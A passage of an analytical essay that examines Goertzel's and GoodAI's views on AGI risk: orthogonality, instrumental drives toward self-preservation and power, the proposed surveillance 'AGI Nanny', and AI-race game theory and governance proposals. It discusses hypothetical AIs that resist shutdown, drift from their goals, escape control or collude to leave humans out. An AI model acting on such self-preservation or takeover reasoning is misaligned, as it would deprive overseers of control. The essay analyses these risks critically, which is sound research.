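Goertzel also made a moral argument for going ahead with AGI in the 2010 post. Many people die every day, and he expected AGI to cure diseases and greatly extend human life. He also doubted that unaided human minds could manage the other dangerous technologies already under development. He replied to the commenter who had mentioned the Holocaust that avoiding beneficial AGI out of speculative fear was more like "killing my grandma".

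One can put rough numbers on this. Suppose that AGI would prevent *D* deaths a year, that *N* people are alive, and that a delay of *t* years lowers the probability of extinction by *r*. The delay then saves more lives than it costs if

*rN* > *Dt*.

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people die each year. Even if AGI prevented all those deaths from its first day, delaying it by a year would be worth it if that lowered the probability of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by more than about seven points. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept much longer delays for much smaller reductions in that probability.

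Goertzel's argument is therefore stronger when he says that waiting is also dangerous. The *r* in the formula has to be the net reduction in risk. If people would be more likely to destroy themselves with engineered viruses while they wait for AGI, *r* could be close to zero or negative. In the 2015 paper he criticises Bostrom for saying so little about this possibility. But he doesn't estimate either risk, and says only that his intuition is that AGI is more likely to save humanity than to kill it.

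Goertzel writes that it matters a great deal to him personally whether a benevolent AGI arrives in 2030 or 2300, because he will probably be alive in 2030. He credits Bostrom with separating this personal interest from what is best for humanity, for which a delay of a few centuries might make little difference.

In his lectures he also imagines a caveman who warns that farming could kill everybody. The caveman would have been right that a disaster was possible, but humanity progressed by ignoring such warnings. The example is less reassuring than it sounds, because early farming was local. If the people in one valley starved, people elsewhere survived and could learn from it, whereas nobody would be left to learn from an AGI that killed everyone.

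### Stupid goals

Muehlhauser and Goertzel debated in writing between January and May 2012, and much of their discussion was about a machine with the goal of turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called this goal stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser asked what "stupid" could mean here. He argued that the machine would judge the goal by its own standards, not Goertzel's, and would have no reason to adopt a different one, since that would lead to fewer Mickey Mouses.

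In answer, Goertzel suggested that a goal is stupid if a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with it after interacting freely with the world and revising its goals from experience. He also argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation. Much of a real machine's behaviour would therefore come from processes that do not refer to its goals, and these might slowly move it away from some goals and towards others. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, but said that SIAI had none to show that a Mickey Mouse machine was possible either.

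In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Goertzel accepted the orthogonality thesis that almost any level of intelligence might in principle go with almost any goal, but asked who cares about "in principle". He proposed instead an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that in the actual world the probability of having a particular goal differs greatly between levels of intelligence. He made the same point in 2015, arguing that thermodynamics in principle allows a person's head to turn into a three-headed robotic chicken with a passion for Chairman Mao, but nobody spends time worrying about it.

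The comparison is unfair to Bostrom. Physicists can explain why the chicken is improbable: almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms form a chicken. Nobody has a similar calculation for the goals of intelligent machines. A programmer's mistake can also give a machine a bad goal but can't produce the chicken.

Goertzel's one concrete example was also weak. Bostrom had written that a superintelligence that wants only to calculate the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with humane values. Goertzel objected that calculating pi is too simple to need a superintelligence, so a machine with that goal would probably end up with a less idiotic one. A reader pointed out that people with no special reason to care about pi have devoted years to calculating it, inventing new algorithms and building supercomputers, which suggests that a simple goal can occupy an intelligent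 mind indefinitely.

The suggestion about drifting goals doesn't clearly favour humanity, because if the Mickey Mouse machine could drift away from a stupid goal, a friendly machine could also drift away from a good one. Goertzel seems to accept this. In the 2015 paper he lists six beliefs that he attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and agrees with four, including that an AGI with human-friendly goals will probably stop pursuing them if it can modify itself freely. He also partly agrees that a superintelligence would end up with goals that have little in common with human values.

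Goertzel disagrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky only about what happens next. They expect such a machine to treat people as builders treat the ants under a construction site. Goertzel thinks it might find somewhere better to go and leave us alone, and that we can't predict this any more than ants can predict where people will build. His argument justifies uncertainty but gives little reason for optimism.

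### Drives for survival and power

Goertzel also disputes instrumental convergence. He reads Omohundro's paper as an argument about evolution, in which machines that protect themselves and gather resources survive, and others die out. The argument would then apply only to a population of separate, competing AGIs. He doubts that the future will look like that, because AGIs may merge into what he calls a mindplex, a network of minds that are less separate than human minds.

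Muehlhauser replied that he didn't expect such a competition either, and that the argument didn't depend on one. He argued that an intelligent system makes plans and will notice that staying switched on helps with most of them. He was right, because the off-switch inequality involves only a goal and someone who might interfere with it, not rival machines.

Goertzel had a better objection to Bostrom's wording. Bostrom says that certain sub-goals are useful for a "wide range" of final goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Goertzel asked in 2015 whether a wide range meant 90 per cent of possible minds, or 1 per cent, or 0.01 per cent. Nobody knew, and the minds that people build might all fall outside that range. This weakens the claim about "most goals". But it helps Goertzel less than he thinks, because people want machines that carry out long plans in the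 world, and survival and resources are useful to those machines.

In the same paper he argues that machines attached to their own identity and goals would lose a competition with machines without such attachments. A system that can create any successor it can imagine has more designs to choose from than one that can create only successors that continue its own identity, so its successors will probably win. Goertzel concludes that self-preservation and fixed goals may not be universal drives. The reasoning is plausible, but the winners in his example care only about creating the most powerful successors, and people would have at least as much to fear from them as from a machine that wants to protect itself. Goertzel asks whether such a world would be hostile to people but does not answer.

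### From "possible" to "likely"

Goertzel's most persistent complaint is that his opponents prove a disaster is possible and then talk as if they had proved it is likely. In 2012 he asked SIAI to publicly withdraw the Scary Idea, give a rigorous argument for it, or admit it was an intuition. He added that he would stop his own work if anyone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity.

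Muehlhauser, who headed the institute whose staff had been warning people about the Scary Idea, largely conceded the complaint. He said the idea was a common view there, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He said he would work through the arguments and write up the ones for whatever he still believed afterwards.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared two years later. In 2010 Goertzel had named Bostrom among the thinkers who rejected the Scary Idea. He now said that Bostrom had presented it more rigorously than anyone at SIAI, but that his arguments were no stronger. He noted that the chapter titled "Is the default outcome doom?" showed only that doom was plausible, and that no chapter asked whether the default was utopia. He also objected that when Bostrom said "the game is already lost" before anyone notices a fast takeoff, he was assuming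 that the resulting machine would be hostile.

In the 2015 paper, Goertzel noted that Bostrom and Yudkowsky gave no numerical estimates and inferred that they had no rational basis for any. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky has since given one, telling the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. Kraus considers such confidence premature, so Goertzel's complaint still has force. But Kraus also warns sceptics against assuming they have won the argument, because even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Goertzel's only good answer to this has been that delay is dangerous too.

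Goertzel recognised that his own position had the same weakness. At the end of the 2012 dialogue he said he had a strong intuition that OpenCog would become benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could fully argue only that this seemed plausible. He added that in a democracy a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's requires either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This is often true of politics, but it is a poor rule for projects that could kill people who never agreed to take part. Governments already require drug companies to show that a new medicine is safe before they sell it.

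### The 2025 essay

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Goertzel wrote his essay in reply, and says it reaches largely the same conclusion as his 2010 post. As in 2010, he grants that nobody can rule out extinction, but accuses Yudkowsky of leaping from uncertainty to doom and points out that nobody will choose a mind at random. He writes that people will create "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans.

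This is a weaker reply to the book than it was to Salamon, because the book makes a different argument. As Kraus summarises it, Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow modern AI systems instead of crafting them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. Training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, but perhaps not the things its makers intended. Similarly, evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, and those people turned out to love ice cream. This argument doesn't depend on a random mind. It is closer to Sotala's 2012 argument, and Goertzel's essay hardly addresses it.

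A reader made the related criticism under the essay that Goertzel accuses the book of treating beneficial AGI as impossible, when its thesis is about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. Goertzel himself thinks that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, will not become AGI however large they get. He and his colleagues are building Hyperon differently, and aim to give it self-understanding, reflection and moral agency. He could therefore have agreed with much of the book's case against current methods and argued that Hyperon is an exception. He would still have needed evidence that Hyperon's design makes it safer, but the essay describes only what its designers hope for.

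In the 2025 essay, Goertzel expects AGI by about 2029, possibly a little sooner, so the dispute has become more urgent for him. He has also grown surer that intelligence and kindness go together. In 2010 he couldn't say whether intelligence brings empathy, but he now writes that a self-improving intelligence would naturally tend towards nuance and "relational adaptability". He supports this by noting that mammals are both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that humans have broader compassion than most other mammals.

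Goertzel also argues from LLMs, whose behavior developers can influence through training. He takes this as a hint that machines can learn values, and as evidence that intelligence and values are not independent. The first inference is reasonable, though Kraus notes that chatbots still occasionally encourage delusions or suicidal thoughts. The second does not follow, because if developers can train the same kind of system to behave well or badly, its intelligence does not determine its values, which is roughly what Bostrom would predict.

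The essay is more convincing about nearer dangers. Goertzel is most worried about the period between early AGI and superintelligence. If machines eliminate jobs faster than new ones appear, and poorer countries cannot afford a basic income, he expects terrorism and fascist crackdowns. An AGI developed in such a world would have worse owners and teachers. He complains that talk of extinction distracts people from these dangers, but a society in that condition would also be less able to deal with a misaligned machine.

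### The AGI Nanny

Although Goertzel is relaxed about superintelligence, he has made a drastic proposal for controlling technology. He mentioned an "AGI Nanny" in the 2010 post and described it in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011). The machine would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes, which he considers only mildly superhuman. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and control a vast number of robots. It would keep humanity safe while people worked out how to create a good Singularity.

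The Nanny would be built to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and to prevent anyone from developing technologies that threatened its work. It would avoid doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence, and it would have to listen to thoughtful people who believed it was misinterpreting its instructions. It would hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

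Goertzel starts from the claim that nobody can halt technological progress. If the United States stopped work on AI and biotechnology, he expects that China and Russia would take advantage of this rather than stop too. He also argues that small groups can do more and more damage with less money and skill, and that people are losing the ability to watch them all. He asks readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining forces with terrorists. He thinks an "AI Nanny", built to delay the Singularity, would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably produce a good Singularity, and he doesn't want to restrict technology forever. The later journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (Goertzel 2012), also considers a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity permanently.

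Goertzel admits that part of him hates the idea of the Nanny. He compares it to government, which he also finds offensive but wouldn't want to live without. He accepts that installing one would require either close cooperation between the most powerful governments or a single party acting without everyone else's permission.

According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel took them to mean that a Nanny's goals would have to survive radical self-modification, and replied that one could probably build a Nanny that was not designed to modify itself radically. This is a fair reply to part of the objection, but the designers would still have to specify the Nanny's goals, including what a majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. Goertzel calls this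 a tough problem with no perfect solution. He hopes the machine's open-mindedness will catch mistakes, but concedes that it might also misinterpret the instruction to be open-minded.

The Nanny also fits badly with Goertzel's case against stupid goals. When asked why it wouldn't change its goals and become a dictator, he answered that greed and corruption belong to human psychology, and that a machine designed to pursue certain goals has no automatic inclination to change them. Muehlhauser said almost the same about the Mickey Mouse machine a few months later, and Goertzel disagreed. He could reply that the Nanny keeps its goals only because its designers inhibit it from changing them, but careless designers could put the same inhibition into a machine with a terrible goal. If a Nanny could keep its goals for 200 years, the paper-clip machine probably could too.

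### Open development

Goertzel's other political proposal is to develop AGI in the open, with as many people involved as possible. In the 2015 paper he contrasts this with what he calls "Friendly AI vanguardism", the belief that only a small group of exceptionally rational people can be trusted with the problem. He quotes Bostrom's suggestion that an international project might have to isolate its scientists from the rest of the world, and could in principle employ just one. The Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye told him that such a plan was "the highway to tyranny", because whoever had guns and money would control the chosen few. Goertzel also doubted that such a project would happen, since companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were already driving progress in AI.

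OpenCog put his alternative into practice by publishing its code. He has since developed decentralised platforms for AI through SingularityNET and the ASI Alliance. In the 2025 essay, Goertzel argues that an AGI governed by thousands or millions of different people is much less likely to have one narrow, destructive goal. He considers this safer as well as fairer, and compares it to open-source software, which is often more secure because many people can inspect it. He also fears that panic about extinction will drive development underground or lead to regulations that hand control to a small elite.

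Goertzel himself raises the objection that openness also helps bad actors, since anyone could copy open-source AGI code in private and use it to build killer robots. He answered in 2015 that terrorists and dictators would probably move much more slowly than the worldwide community of scientists and programmers, who would reach AGI first. But once that community publishes a working AGI, slower groups only have to copy it and remove the safeguards. The comparison with open-source software fails here, because a public fix protects the people who install it but doesn't stop someone who wants the dangerous version.

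This also conflicts with his argument for the Nanny, which assumed that small groups could do more and more damage with fewer resources. If that is true, public AGI code would increase their capacity for damage even faster, and a Nanny would have to watch everyone with a powerful enough computer. Goertzel did suggest in 2015 that something like a Nanny might emerge from AI-powered "sousveillance", in which ordinary people watch one another and the authorities. That would be less centralised, but he does not explain how it would stop a determined group in time.

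Openness does little about accidents unless the projects can protect people from one another's mistakes. If each of *n* independent projects has a probability *a* of losing control of its AGI, the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*.

If a hundred projects each have an independent 1 per cent risk of producing a runaway AGI, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. Having more projects makes things worse if one runaway AGI is enough to kill everyone, but may help if the other AGIs can contain it, as Goertzel expects. He thinks open development will probably produce several AGIs that have to coordinate with one another, and guesses that this would prevent disasters better than a single project.

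Kraus independently offers some support for this idea, pointing out that billions of other capable AI agents could exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and some might stop it from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, so they could cooperate and leave people out. Goertzel's confidence in having many AGIs therefore depends on most of them being friendly, which he and Yudkowsky have disagreed about since the visit to Webmind.

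## GoodAI: safety research and the AI race

Goertzel expected AGI to be safer if many groups worked on it. Marek Rosa worried that groups competing to build it first would neglect safety, even though his own company, GoodAI, was competing too. Tara Chklovski, who interviewed him in March 2018 for the education group Iridescent, described GoodAI's mission as developing general AI "as quickly as possible". Between 2016 and 2018, the company ran workshops and a prize competition on how to keep a race to AGI from ending in disaster.

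### Fast research, slow release

Rosa told Chklovski that he chose to work on AGI because it would help with everything else. He saw no point in working on space travel, for example, if an AGI could later solve it for him. "Maybe it's more risky," he said, but the outcome could "enable everything". This argument covers only the best outcome, since an AGI powerful enough to solve every other problem could also do damage on the same scale.

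He addressed the charge that speed and safety conflict in an August 2017 interview with the technology magazine Red Herring. He said that a general AI "will have the values of its creator", and that well-meaning developers should work hard on both algorithms and safety, and not postpone development without reason, to make it more likely that they got there before "some villain". He also told them not to get carried away by the prospect of success, and to test whether they had got the safety and the values right before deploying a powerful AI, despite any commercial temptation to hurry.

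Rosa therefore favoured fast research and slow release. This position is consistent, but its weakest part is the claim about the creator's values. The extinction argument is largely about well-meaning people who fail to give a machine the values they intended, and Rosa said in the same interview that nobody yet had algorithms that could learn and keep such values. GoodAI hoped to teach these values through a graded curriculum. Its chief operating officer, Olga Afanasjeva, said in Velinger's *Prague meeting brings together top researchers in artificial intelligence* (2018) that test environments and emergency shutdown buttons were useful, but that teaching an AGI human values was more important.

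A company that has hurried through its research will also find it hard to slow down just before release, when its rivals may be only weeks behind. GoodAI made this problem the main subject of its safety work.

### Roadmaps and workshops

GoodAI's AI Roadmap Institute compared roadmaps for safety as well as research. In a 2016 conference abstract, Rosa divided the roadmaps into those that describe how to build general AI and "Safety/Futuristic" ones, which describe how to keep humanity safe once such AI exists.

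The institute held a workshop on the AI race in Prague on 29 May 2017. Four of the six participants worked for GoodAI, and another was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They published their conclusions as *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017). They expected the first AGI's abilities to grow exponentially, giving whoever built it a decisive lead. Hawkins rejects a similar premise about a rapid takeoff. The participants feared that developers who expected such a lead would stop doing "lengthy and tedious" safety work.

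Because nobody knew how long the race would last, they suggested planning with probabilities, such as a 25 per cent chance of AGI within 15 years and a 75 per cent chance that it would take between 15 and 400 years. They also worried that if researchers kept predicting AGI and it failed to appear, people might ignore a later warning that was correct. They proposed that developers cooperate on safety problems that matter on any timescale, such as understanding why an AI system makes its decisions. This would not require developers to agree on when AGI would come.

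Afanasjeva and colleagues also proposed an "AI safety helpline", which would let developers get advice without revealing who they were or what they were building. This would remove the risk of giving away secrets to a competitor when asking for help, but safety work would still take time, which makes it unattractive in a race.

They wanted safety research to be open, but warned that some seemingly helpful cooperation might make AI less safe. They cited a 2016 model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which teams take more risks when they know more about one another's progress. A team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions. Sharing safety methods is therefore better than sharing how close each team is to AGI.

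A second workshop, in Tokyo on 13 October 2017, had fourteen participants, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk. In their report, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership no longer aimed to avoid the race. They thought competition was natural and could be useful, so they preferred to "manage or guide" it.

The participants described two ways the race might go. One developer might get years ahead of everyone else and dominate, much as Britain used its lead in technology to build an empire covering a quarter of the Earth's land. Or several might advance together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did early in the space race. The report's working assumption was that companies in 2017 were competing over narrow AI and talented staff, and that a winner-takes-all race for self-improving AGI might begin in about 15 years. The participants paired each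 assumption with a counter-assumption. For instance, AGI might require a huge, well-funded project, or a small group might build it from a few important insights. GoodAI had only about twenty researchers, so it presumably hoped the second was true.

Rosa and colleagues also wrote that people were at that time a greater risk than AI itself, and that fearmongering could lead to overregulation. Their most useful suggestion was that it "needs to be okay to come second". A developer that expects to lose everything if it comes second has a strong reason to take risks.

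### Why two careful developers might hurry

In a made-up example, two developers, A and B, are trying to build the first AGI, which is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Each can work carefully or hastily. If both work the same way, each has an even chance of winning, but if only one is hasty, that one always wins. A carefully built AGI is safe, while a hastily built one has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, in which nobody gets the prize and each developer loses 100.

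| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets −20, B gets 60 |
| **A is hasty** | A gets 60, B gets −20 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

The 60, for example, comes from an 80 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 100. A does better by hurrying whether B is careful (60 rather than 50) or hasty (20 rather than −20). The same is true for B, so both hurry. Each gets 20 instead of the 50 they would have had if both had been careful, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 20 per cent.

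More fear of disaster solves only part of the problem. Suppose that both developers think a disaster would cost them 1,000. If A is confident that B will be careful, A will be careful too, because hurrying is now worth −120. But if A expects B to hurry, there will be a 20 per cent chance of disaster whatever A does. Hurrying is then worth −160 to A and being careful −200, so A hurries. (The result could change if having two hasty developers made a disaster much more likely than having one.)

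Requiring the winner to share the prize helps more. If a disaster is again worth −100, but the winner keeps 60 and gives the loser 40, hurrying against a careful rival is worth only 28, compared with 50 for being careful. Two developers who trust each other will both be careful. But a developer who expects the other to hurry will still hurry, because hurrying is then worth 20 and being careful is worth 12.

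An enforceable agreement can work even without trust. Suppose the prize again goes entirely to the winner, and inspectors fine any developer they catch being hasty. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the probability of being caught. It has to be more than 10 to stop A from hurrying when B is careful, and more than 40 when B is hasty. If the fine is 60 and inspectors catch half of all violations, the expected fine is 30, which is enough only if the developers trust each other. If inspectors catch 80 per cent, the expected fine is 48, and each developer does better by being careful whatever the other does.

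The inspectors also have to act before anyone builds a powerful AGI, because its developer might be able to ignore a fine. One of the open questions Rosa and colleagues listed was what would make the winner of the race keep to earlier agreements. RAND has since published a formal model of the race in which players face a similar choice, weighing the advantage of being first against the risks of accelerating.

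The example also shows a drawback of Rosa's argument about the villain. If A sees B as a villain and counts B's victory as a loss of 50, being careful alongside a careful B is worth only 25 to A, while hurrying is still worth 60. The expected fine needed to deter A from hurrying rises from 10 to 35. Rosa may be right that some developers are worse than others, but a developer who believes this about a rival is harder to keep in an agreement, and the rival may believe the same.

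### The prize competition

GoodAI had set aside $5 million for its General AI Challenge, a series of competitions on problems in building AGI. On 18 January 2018 it opened a round called "Solving the AI Race", with $15,000 in prizes. Rosa's *Launch of “Solving the AI Race” round of the General AI Challenge* (2018) names two dangers for entrants to address: developers might neglect safety or break agreements in order to use AI sooner, and a small group might keep the benefits. Entrants could send in policies, analyses of the race or better ways to study it.

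*Solving the AI Race* reports that 194 people from 41 countries had registered by the deadline of 18 May, and that GoodAI had received 59 entries. The staff read all of them and passed an anonymous shortlist to five judges: Rosa, the technology investor Rodolfo Rosini, and the researchers Danit Gal, Virginia Dignum and Roman Yampolskiy. The judges scored each entry from 0 to 3 on its likely impact, its feasibility, its ethics, its novelty and whether the people involved would accept it. GoodAI had originally planned for industry leaders to judge the best entries separately and award a prize for "business acceptance", which would have better tested whether companies would adopt an idea.

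Three entries won $3,000 each and three won $2,000, as Worley (2018) lists in *Solving the AI Race Finalists*:

- Kesavan Athimoolam, a freelancer working on brain-inspired AGI, wrote about ways to mitigate the problems of the race ($3,000).
- Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger classified global solutions to the problem of AI safety ($3,000).
- Ehrik Aldana offered a theory of how countries' views of AI's benefits and harms, and their capacity to develop it, affect their willingness to coordinate ($3,000).
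- David Klimek proposed a framework for managing the risks of AI and AGI ($2,000).
- Gordon Worley proposed that AGI developers regulate themselves through a joint organisation ($2,000).
- Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho proposed a guild of AI engineers ($2,000).

Worley's proposal in *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation* deals most directly with the incentives in the example. He argues that a self-regulatory organisation might lead developers to favour safety over capabilities and to cooperate. But the industry would have to punish its own members, and a developer close to winning the race could leave the organisation.

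The judges concluded that no entry was a complete and robust solution. In *Solving the AI Race finalists* (2018), Rosa promised to keep working on the problem and said the next round would probably use concrete performance measures and test how robust the solutions were. GoodAI does not appear to have held that round.

In September 2018 GoodAI published its own, more detailed roadmap, *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI*. It describes three scenarios for an imaginary company, C1. In the most dangerous one, C1 builds an AGI, grows anxious because others are close behind, releases it before it is safe and loses control of it. If the AGI improves itself exponentially, people never regain control. If it improves more slowly, C1 and the groups affected may have time to form a consortium and bring it back under control.

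In another scenario, developers take safety seriously, and the outcome depends on whether they trust one another. They might create a global organisation called "United AI", modelled on the United Nations, to work together on algorithms and safety. If they work in secret, several AGIs with different owners might fight for control or reach a stable balance, or C1 might keep a monopoly. In the last scenario, the transition from narrow AI is gradual, which gives governments and companies time to build institutions and trust.

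GoodAI concluded that a consortium was one of the keys to avoiding disaster. The roadmap clearly shows how much depends on the speed of self-improvement, but it contains little about how to get competitors to join. GoodAI had held the competition to find the right incentives, and it still described finding them as one of the biggest remaining challenges.

### What happened to the proposals

Five of the competition's winners discussed their ideas at a conference that GoodAI co-organised in Prague in August 2018, on a panel with participants from the United Nations and DARPA, the American military research agency. Yampolskiy invited the winners to submit papers to a journal issue he was involved with. But no government or major AI company appears to have adopted any of the six proposals.

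Eight years later, agreements about the race are still mostly voluntary. On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build ways to shut models down, even during training. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". All signatories promised to share information and set up early warning systems.

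These measures would make it easier to find out when a developer was being hasty, but the example also requires a penalty, which the Paris Call leaves to national authorities. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signatories set no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement lacks enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so a company that did still has to worry about powerful rivals that have not made the same commitments.

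### The letter on autonomous weapons

Rosa also worried about people using AI to kill. In August 2017 he and 115 other leaders of AI and robotics companies signed an open letter to the United Nations about lethal autonomous weapons. They warned of a "third revolution in warfare" (Conn 2017, *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*) and ended the letter by imploring governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers" (Stop Killer Robots 2017).

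Rosa gave his reasons in *My view on the recent call to regulate autonomous weapons* (2017). He argued that engineers could not guarantee that such weapons would work predictably, and that someone could hack them. They could also make terrorism easier, because attackers would no longer risk their own lives. The price alarmed him most: he estimated that a drone might cost about $100, while the United States had spent an average of $2.1 million on each soldier it deployed in Afghanistan. The comparison is crude, since a $100 drone cannot do everything a soldier does. But even at a hundred times that price, such weapons would be cheap enough to let small groups do what once required an army.

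He stressed that he opposed only military robots that are armed and decide for themselves "who, or what, to kill". He expected some countries to ignore a ban, but denied that others would have to copy them. He wrote that the mafia uses torture and kidnapping, and the police fight it without doing the same. Countries that broke the ban might also face economic sanctions. This is the same solution as the fine in the example, but sanctions work only if inspectors can tell whether a drone chose its own target. That is hard because the difference may be entirely in the software.

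Rosa was less certain about the ban than his signature suggests. Two months later, in *AI Race Avoidance* (2017), he listed whether a ban was a good idea among the questions for future discussion.

### How much safety work there was

Most of GoodAI's safety work was about governance. It consisted of the two workshops and their reports, the prize competition and the roadmaps. Afanasjeva also co-wrote *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2020), a white paper on coordination between great powers. The paper came out of a 2018 meeting at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with emerging technologies.

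GoodAI did a fair amount of public engagement, though much of it was brief. Rosa signed the letter, gave interviews, and spoke about the ethics of AI at a Singularity University summit. His colleague Marek Havrda took part in a *Politico* event on AI regulation. Raising awareness was also one of the prize competition's stated aims.

GoodAI did very little technical alignment research, meaning research on methods for making a machine pursue the goals its makers intend. The first round of its General AI Challenge, in 2017, was technical and attracted over 500 registrations, but it tested whether programs could build up skills gradually. This was mainly capabilities research, though GoodAI hoped to use the same kind of learning to teach values.

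The spending was also modest. The $15,000 in prizes for solving the AI race was 0.3 per cent of the $5 million fund, though this leaves out the cost of staff and workshops, and GoodAI was a small company. Rosa had said the race might kill people before anyone built an AGI, but he put far more of his money into building one.

### After 2018

GoodAI's interest in the AI race seems to have faded after 2018. The grant programme it started in 2020 was for research related to Badger, its design for an AI made of many identical parts that learn to work together. In *Marek Rosa*, an interview with the Czech AI association prg.ai from about 2022, Rosa says that GoodAI had rejected applications that strayed from this focus. He doesn't mention a safety programme.

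Rosa then came to believe, because of ChatGPT, that AGI was close. In GoodAI's *CzechCrunch Interview with Marek Rosa* (2023), he was asked whether later versions could threaten humanity, and said it was "mostly up to us" whether the science fiction turned out well. He was firmer in April 2023, soon after Elon Musk and others called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models. In GoodAI's *Forbes Interview with Marek Rosa* (2023), he called demands to slow down "downright foolish". He thought ten years of hysteria had improved nothing, and that people would make AI safer by building systems and testing them carefully, not by writing theoretical articles.

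Rosa also said in the *Forbes* interview that AI was as unlikely to kill everyone as a meteor. He gave no reasoning, and the comparison is poor because astronomers can track large asteroids and predict their paths, but nobody can do this for AI. He said that if there were billions of autonomous agents like the ones GoodAI was developing, "no one would have a chance to control them". He was reassured because the agents ran in a video game and worked slowly enough for his staff to watch them. Both protections are temporary, and he expected the agents to get faster.

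He had shown the same dislike of panic in 2017, when he complained about "doomsday tweets". But the pause was meant to get competitors to slow down together, the kind of idea he had offered prizes for in 2018. He could reasonably have objected that nobody would enforce it, but he objected to slowing down at all. By then he also had commercial reasons to move quickly, since he was seeking $10–20 million from investors and planned to release the game within months.

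GoodAI's main AI project is now a swarm of autonomous drones. Rosa announced in *Prometheus* (2025) that four engineers had built two working prototypes in four months, and that he was turning the project into a separate business, GoodAI Swarm Robotics. A person gives the drones a goal, such as searching a floor for survivors. A language model receives a text description of the camera's view and replies with commands, such as taking off or moving to a point, which ordinary flight software carries out. The model ran in the cloud at first, but GoodAI aims to run it on the drone so that it can work without a radio link. GoodAI (2026) announced a second prototype in June and asked fire brigades, inspection companies and others to try it. Neither the project nor Rosa's description of his current work includes research on AGI safety or the AI race.

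The drones also have military uses. On the project's web page, *Prometheus*, GoodAI describes them as "dual-use by design" and invites investment from defence funds. It says it will start with rescue and industrial work but is open to defence uses that fit "European security and democratic values". The military use it names is logistics where an enemy is jamming signals.

None of this breaks Rosa's 2017 commitment to oppose weapons that choose their own targets, since GoodAI has not announced any plan to arm its drones. But he had warned that someone could add explosives to cheap, intelligent drones like these, and he had told Red Herring that people might turn machines built for other purposes into weapons. GoodAI plans to license its software to other drone makers and open it to outside developers, which will make it harder to control how they use it. A condition about democratic values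 does not rule out arming the drones, because democracies also have armies.

GoodAI justifies the project by saying that this technology "will exist" and that the question is who builds it and where. This is the argument about the villain again. It is reasonable for rescue drones, which Europe may well want to make itself, but much less reassuring for weapons, where Rosa had once argued that decent countries need not copy those that break the rules.

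GoodAI says that it keeps a human "in command", setting the goals and limits while the drones fly themselves. That works well for searching a burning building. But the drones are meant for places where no signal can reach them. If a customer armed one and sent it to find targets in such a place, no human could approve its attacks, and the drone's software would have to choose whom to kill.

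## Vicarious, NNAISENSE and Geometric Intelligence: three further cases

GoodAI spent some money on trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. Vicarious, NNAISENSE and Geometric Intelligence are not known to have done the same, so the evidence of what their founders thought comes from open letters, articles and interviews. There is very little such evidence for Scott Phoenix of Vicarious.

### What the founders of Vicarious signed

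In January 2015, Phoenix and his co-founder Dileep George signed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with powerful technologies. They were among the first of thousands to sign. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), written when the letter had just over 70 signatures, names "both co-founders of Vicarious".

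The signatories called for more research on making AI reliable and useful, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not mention extinction. Yudkowsky and Bostrom signed it, but so did Goertzel, who had argued against them for years. A signature therefore shows that someone thought safety research was worth doing, but gives almost no evidence of how dangerous they thought AGI was.

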